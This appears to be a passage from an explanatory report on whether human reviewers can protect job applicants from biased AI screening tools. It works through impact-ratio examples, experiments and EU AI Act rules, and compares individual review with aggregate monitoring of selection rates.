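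These gaps are serious for applicants but much smaller than those in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. With equal numbers of applicants from two groups, a tool with an impact ratio of 0.84 gives the favoured group about 54 of every 100 recommendations. In the experiment, the moderately biased AI gave it about 75 and the severely biased AI gave it all 100. If reviewers with no preference between the groups passed on four fifths of the tool's bias, the final ratio would be about 0.87. With a tool whose ratio was 0.7, the final ratio would be about 0.75. Reviewers who behaved like the volunteers could therefore still produce a ratio below the American warning line, but only if the tool's own ratio was already well below it.

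A milder bias might also be harder for a reviewer to notice. And a tool's ratio depends on how employers use it. Some pymetrics clients saw a red, yellow and green scale or five levels instead of a yes or no. An employer that considered only the top level would let fewer people through, and a small difference in average scores usually produces a larger gap at a stricter cut-off.

The records may not represent other software, because pymetrics scored games rather than résumés and the data end in 2022. They are also incomplete, because only about 40% of applicants stated their race. The study has no data on whom human recruiters would have chosen from the same applicants, so it cannot establish Stanford HAI's claim that the tools "increase racial bias". The nearest comparison in the paper is a field experiment that found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7%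 of positions at large American companies. That experiment used invented applicants and measured callbacks, so its 7% is not directly comparable with the 11% here.

Bommasani and colleagues do not know what recruiters did with the recommendations. They believe that employers rejected, without further review, most applicants whom the models did not recommend, because each position attracted about 2,400 applications on average. If so, the experiments apply only to applicants who reached a recruiter, and recruiters did nothing to change the effect of the software's bias on the rest.

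The same software may also screen an applicant more than once, while experiments treat each choice separately. In these records, 10% of people who applied for four positions were not recommended for any of them. Among those who applied for ten, 4% were not recommended for any, which is more than would be expected if each model had judged them independently. A careful recruiter at one company might still have noticed such an applicant, but only if recruiters there looked at people the software had not recommended.

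## Can human review protect applicants from a biased screening tool?

Human review can protect some applicants from a biased screening tool, but it is a weak safeguard on its own. A reviewer has to see an applicant's file, recognise that the tool has treated the person unfairly, be willing and able to overrule it, and then do so in that person's favour. The experiments showed reviewers every candidate, so they could not test the first step. Employers can find more of the bias by also counting how many people from each group get through, because some biases cannot be seen in a single slate of candidates.

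### Applicants whom the reviewer never sees

Suppose that 1,000 equally qualified people apply for a job, half of them white and half from another group. A screening tool forwards 100 of them to a reviewer, 74 white and 26 from the other group, which is roughly the preference of the moderately biased AI in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. The reviewer ignores the tool's scores, has no preference between the groups, and picks ten people to interview. On average, the ten will include

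10 × 74 ÷ 100 = 7.4 white candidates

10 × 26 ÷ 100 = 2.6 candidates from the other group

Both groups started with 500 applicants, so the impact ratio is 2.6 ÷ 7.4 = 0.35. The ratio was also 0.35 before the review, so a perfectly even-handed reviewer did not change it.

If the same reviewer had chosen from all 1,000 applicants, they would have picked about five people from each group. Pass-through is therefore 1, even though the reviewer ignored the tool. In an experiment that showed the reviewer every candidate, pass-through would be 0. So the experimental results may make human review look more protective than it is at companies where software has already rejected most applicants. Bommasani and colleagues believe software did this at many of the employers in their records.

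The reviewer could restore the balance by picking five people from each group, but that would mean interviewing 19% of the 26 candidates from one group and 7% of the 74 from the other. Nothing in the files would justify this difference, because all 100 people are equally qualified. To see a reason for it, the reviewer would have to know that the tool had turned away 474 people from the first group and 426 from the second.

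A reviewer who read a random sample of the rejected applications would learn that the tool was rejecting good applicants, and could rescue some of them. But the reviewer might not notice the bias, because a sample of 100 would look almost balanced, with about 53 people from the disfavoured group and 47 white people.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes systems that give people a shortlist with a guaranteed minimum chance of containing the right option. For certain tasks, people are more accurate when they must choose from that shortlist. But a guarantee that holds on average could still fail more often for one group, and a reviewer who sees only the shortlist would not find out.

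### Recognising bias in a single slate

A reviewer who sees every candidate still can't tell from one lopsided recommendation that a tool is biased, because a fair tool will sometimes make the same recommendation by chance. With four equally good candidates, two white (A and B) and two from another group (C and D), a tool that recommends two has six possible pairs to choose from: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. A fair tool that picks at random will recommend both white candidates one time in six and both of the others one time in six, so a third of its recommendations will include only one group.

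Impact ratios can mislead even in somewhat larger groups. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* gives an example in which ten women and ten men apply and a tool picks three of the women and four of the men for interview. The impact ratio is 0.75, below the usual warning line of 0.8, but seven interviews can't be split evenly, so this is the most balanced result possible. The paper points out that the overseer or a supervisor often has to decide whether such a result is really unfair, and that it is unclear whether they must accept the vendor's definition of fairness.

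To tell a tool's preference from luck, the reviewer would have to keep a count. Suppose that the reviewer records every slate on which the tool favours one group over the other. An even tool favours white candidates on 50% of these slates, and the biased tool does so on 74%. The reviewer wants a test that would wrongly accuse an even tool no more than about 5% of the time and would catch the biased one 80% of the time. A standard formula gives the number of slates needed:

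n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.74 × 0.26)) ÷ (0.74 − 0.5)]²

n = [(0.823 + 0.369) ÷ 0.24]² ≈ 25

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and 80% targets. The square roots measure how much each tool's count can vary by chance, and 0.24 is the difference the reviewer is trying to detect. The reviewer would flag the tool as biased if it favoured white candidates on at least 17 of 25 slates. An unbiased tool would reach 17 by chance about 5% of the time, and the biased tool would reach it about 82% of the time.

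Wilson and colleagues' volunteers each saw only three slates with AI recommendations, too few to identify a moderate bias. An extreme bias can be detected from fewer slates, since a fair tool picking at random would recommend both white candidates on two slates in a row only once in 36 times. But the reviewer has to be looking for the pattern, and most people in the German experiment did not report a bias even though matched careers made the errors visible.

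Milder biases take far longer to detect. If the tool favoured one group on 54% of slates, roughly what the average impact ratio in pymetrics' records implies for Black applicants, a reviewer would need about 960 slates to detect the bias, by the same formula. A manager who handled two a month would need 40 years. Real candidates also differ in their qualifications, so the reviewer would first have to work out which slates had candidates similar enough to count.

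Some biases can be detected from a single applicant's file. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores the answers. Poor sound causes transcription errors that can lower applicants' scores, especially if their first language is not English. In the example, a warning tool monitors transcription errors and sound quality, and the hiring manager can set the score aside and judge the applicant independently. The manager can see that a transcript is garbled without reviewing 25 slates, but this safeguard works only for faults that someone has already identified.

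Software could also check how a tool treats each individual. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that runs while a system is in use and looks for unfairness in the relation between its inputs and outputs. In hiring, a simple version would score the same application again with a different name. If the score changed, the reviewer would know that the name mattered. The check would miss a tool that ignored names but marked people down for foreign employers or membership of a Black student association, unless someone thought to vary those details too.

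### Time, authority and incentives

A reviewer who suspects bias must still act on that suspicion to protect applicants. In *Better together?*, a legal analysis of human oversight, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) list three common reasons why a person's involvement makes no difference: too little time, too little training, and no formal authority to overrule the software. They cite European data protection guidance under which oversight is meaningful only if the person has "the authority and competence to change the decision".

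Employers can also undermine the reviewers they appoint. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets may reward people for accepting the AI's output quickly. They add that people who rely on AI get less practice at the task, so they may gradually lose the expertise to judge its output. For instance, a recruiter who has read only highly scored applications for several years may find it harder to recognise a good one that the tool has given a low score.

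In experiments, warnings and explanations meant to make reviewers more careful have not reliably stopped them from following biased recommendations. Employers can more directly control reviewers' workload, their targets, and what happens to those who often disagree with the software.

### Overruling the tool in the right direction

Reviewers who often overrule a biased tool do not necessarily remove its bias, even if they treat both groups alike. In the invented example below, 500 people from each of two groups apply, and reviewers consider every applicant. In both groups, they reject 20% of the people the tool recommends and advance 10% of those it does not.

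| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| People the tool recommends | 150 | 90 |
| Of these, people the reviewers reject | 30 | 18 |
| Others whom the reviewers advance | 35 | 41 |
| People who go forward | 155 | 113 |

The tool's impact ratio is 90 ÷ 150 = 0.60, and the final ratio is 113 ÷ 155 = 0.73. Review has helped group B, but the result is still below the 0.8 warning line. When reviewers overrule the tool at the same rates for both groups, the gap in selection rates shrinks to

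1 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.70

of its original size, here from 12 percentage points to 8.4. The gap shrinks because the reviewers' own decisions partly replace the tool's. To close it completely by advancing more people from group B, they would have to rescue 83 of the 410 whom the tool passed over. That is 20%, twice the rate for group A. If the applicants are equally qualified, careful reviewers should find more mistakes in group B's rejections, but only if they judge those applications independently of the tool.

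Reviewers can also make outcomes less fair by overruling a tool. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* notes that a person can correctly interpret a fair result and still make an unfair decision, as some managers at the Swedish retailer may have done. At Jobindex, by contrast, the group that recruiters chose from the AI's list was more balanced than the AI's top recommendations, although *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* cannot show that the recruiters were correcting a bias they had noticed.

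### Whether the law should rely on reviewers

The EU AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk (*BiasLab*, 2026), so vendors must design it for effective human oversight, and employers must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules start to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

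Gaudeul and colleagues, who ran an experiment for the European Commission, doubt that individual reviewers can prevent discrimination. They distinguish between "systemic" oversight, which checks that the AI is fair before anyone uses it, and "individual" oversight, which lets a person overrule its results. In their experiment, individual oversight did not make up for a failure of systemic oversight, because professionals gave a discriminatory AI as much weight as a fair one. The researchers recommend moving from reliance on individuals to a system of oversight that also checks the reviewers. In workshops about the results, policymakers and experts on fair AI stressed that assessing what happens to people matters more than checking whether an organisation has followed the rules.

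This was arguably a poor version of human review, because the professionals never saw how their earlier choices had affected women or foreigners. They also greatly reduced the effect of the AI's bias by mostly ignoring its advice. But reviewers who ignore any AI's advice would also get no benefit from a tool that was fairer than they were.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues more broadly that such policies give a false sense of security and help vendors and government agencies avoid accountability for the harm that algorithms do. In hiring, an employer could answer a complaint about biased software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and could then blame that person if they failed to correct the bias.

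Green would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the algorithm. An agency would first have to justify using it at all and provide empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Few employers could provide such evidence today, because hardly any research has measured whether working recruiters correct a biased tool.

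This proposal is harder to apply to private companies, which do not normally ask the public to approve their recruitment methods, although a regulator could demand the same evidence. A strict burden of proof might also harm the applicants it is supposed to protect. Recruiters discriminate without AI too, and a company that could not prove that its human review worked might have to keep a process more biased than the tool it wanted to introduce. In Avery and colleagues' web developer experiment, reviewers who did not see AI scores favoured men more than those who did, which suggests that this could happen.

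Corrêa and colleagues defend human review partly on the usual grounds of accountability and attention to individual circumstances, which apply even if reviewers are poor at finding bias. They say that software cannot be legally liable for harm. A manager might support an employee who misses deadlines after a bereavement, while a performance system might mark the person down. A recruiter could similarly make allowances for an applicant who had left work to look after a relative.

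But holding someone accountable for a decision requires a way to tell that it was wrong, and an applicant has little basis for challenging a single choice between equally good candidates. Applicants can hold the reviewer or employer accountable for a pattern of such choices only if someone records it.

Corrêa and colleagues hope the AI Act will make review work, but they also criticise it. The Act gives vendors most of the responsibility for designing oversight measures, although employers know more about the jobs and the applicants. It does not require employers to give reviewers enough time, and it does not address the risk that explanations will make people trust a faulty system more. The burden could fall on individual reviewers, whom they call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain".

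They want vendors and employers to agree on how oversight will work before anyone uses the tool. They also want vendors to build interfaces that employers can adapt, for example so that reviewers see the AI's recommendation only after making their own assessment. An employer cannot add that safeguard if the software always displays the score first.

Gaube and colleagues' framework is more specific about who should do what. Under this framework, oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces harm, so having a reviewer is not enough by itself. In their interview example, a hiring manager considers each applicant, a technician watches how scores for different groups change over time, and compliance officers decide whether problems others report amount to unfairness. Either the technician or the compliance officers can stop the software. When the researchers worked through the hiring case,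 they found that two people formally responsible for oversight might each leave a problem to the other.

This design is plausible, but nobody has shown that it reduces discrimination. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis by filling in a template for each. This tested whether the template helped people find gaps in their plans, and it involved no real applicants. They also warn that oversight can create an illusion of control if it gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

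The evidence supports the critics on the narrower point that an employer can't assume a human reviewer will protect applicants from a biased tool. It doesn't show that review is useless, and both sides want organisations to examine the whole process. They differ mainly over what to do while evidence is lacking. Green would not let an agency adopt the algorithm yet, while Corrêa and colleagues would use the coming guidelines and technical standards to improve human review.

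Aylin Caliskan, who worked on the experiment with Wilson, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), "I don't want to place all the responsibility on people using AI." She wants developers to reduce the bias in their systems and lawmakers to act as well. If the tool is less biased, applicants depend less on a reviewer noticing the bias.

### What employers can learn from counting

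In aggregate monitoring, an employer compares selection rates between groups across many decisions. This would expose the bias at once in the first example, which had 1,000 applicants. If a fair tool forwarded 100 people from an evenly divided pool, between 41 and 59 of them would be white about 95% of the time, but the tool in the example forwarded 74 white applicants. One vacancy with many applicants can therefore provide stronger evidence than a reviewer could collect from 25 slates, as long as the employer also counts the people the tool rejected.

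Gaudeul and colleagues suggest monitoring reviewers' overrides as well as the final outcomes. An employer could record whom the tool recommended, whom the reviewer advanced, and why they disagreed. At the Swedish retailer, such a record would have shown a balanced list followed by unbalanced interviews, directing attention to the managers. But override rates can mislead. In the example with groups A and B, reviewers overruled the tool equally often for both groups, yet most of its bias remained. An employer therefore needs to look at selection rates before and after review, as well as overrides.

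The two methods find different problems, so neither can replace the other.

| Problem | Reviewing one case at a time | Monitoring many decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The software misreads one person's interview or degree | Can find it if the reviewer checks the original | Usually misses it |
| The tool consistently prefers one group among equal candidates | Usually misses it, because each choice looks reasonable | Can find it with enough decisions |
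| The tool rejects people before a reviewer sees them | Misses it | Can find it if the count starts with all applicants |
| Reviewers add a bias of their own | Unlikely to find it | Can find it by comparing results before and after review |
| One group has fewer qualified applicants for a particular job | Can take qualifications into account | May mistake this for bias |

The last row shows a serious limitation. It is reasonable to expect equal selection rates when applicants are equally qualified, as in the examples here, but real groups of applicants may differ in their qualifications. An employer can compare people with similar qualifications, but the result then depends on which qualifications the employer counts. If a requirement has little to do with the job and excludes more people from one group, adjusting for it will hide the bias it causes.

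An audit's result also depends on which groups it compares. Suppose that 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply, and a tool forwards 20, 40, 40 and 20 of them respectively. It has forwarded 60 of the 200 applicants of each race and 60 of the 200 of each sex, so the impact ratios for race and sex are both a perfect 1.0. Yet Black men go forward only half as often as Black women or white men. This is a practical concern, given how badly Black men fared in Wilson and Caliskan's audit of language models. Yet Wilson and Caliskan (2025) point out in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* that few laws require audits of hiring software.

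The figures are less reliable for smaller groups, and an employer that hires ten people a year may never make enough decisions to identify a moderate bias. A vendor could combine data from many clients, but pooling has the drawback already seen with pymetrics' records. Employers also need to know which groups applicants belong to, and many applicants don't say. Employers can still hide this information from reviewers, as Jobindex does.

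Employers could test both review and monitoring before relying on them. *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, Baldini's doctoral project on EU law, suggests using regulatory sandboxes, where organisations try out technology under a regulator's supervision. According to the European Parliament's timeline, every EU country should have at least one AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027. An employer could use one to check whether its reviewers correct a tool's known bias, and whether its monitoring would find that bias if they did not.

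Monitoring protects applicants only if someone acts on the results. A yearly audit could leave a new bias in place for months, and by the time the figures clearly show it, the applicants it harmed have already been rejected. Fixing the tool helps only later applicants, unless the employer also reopens the earlier applications while it still has jobs to offer.
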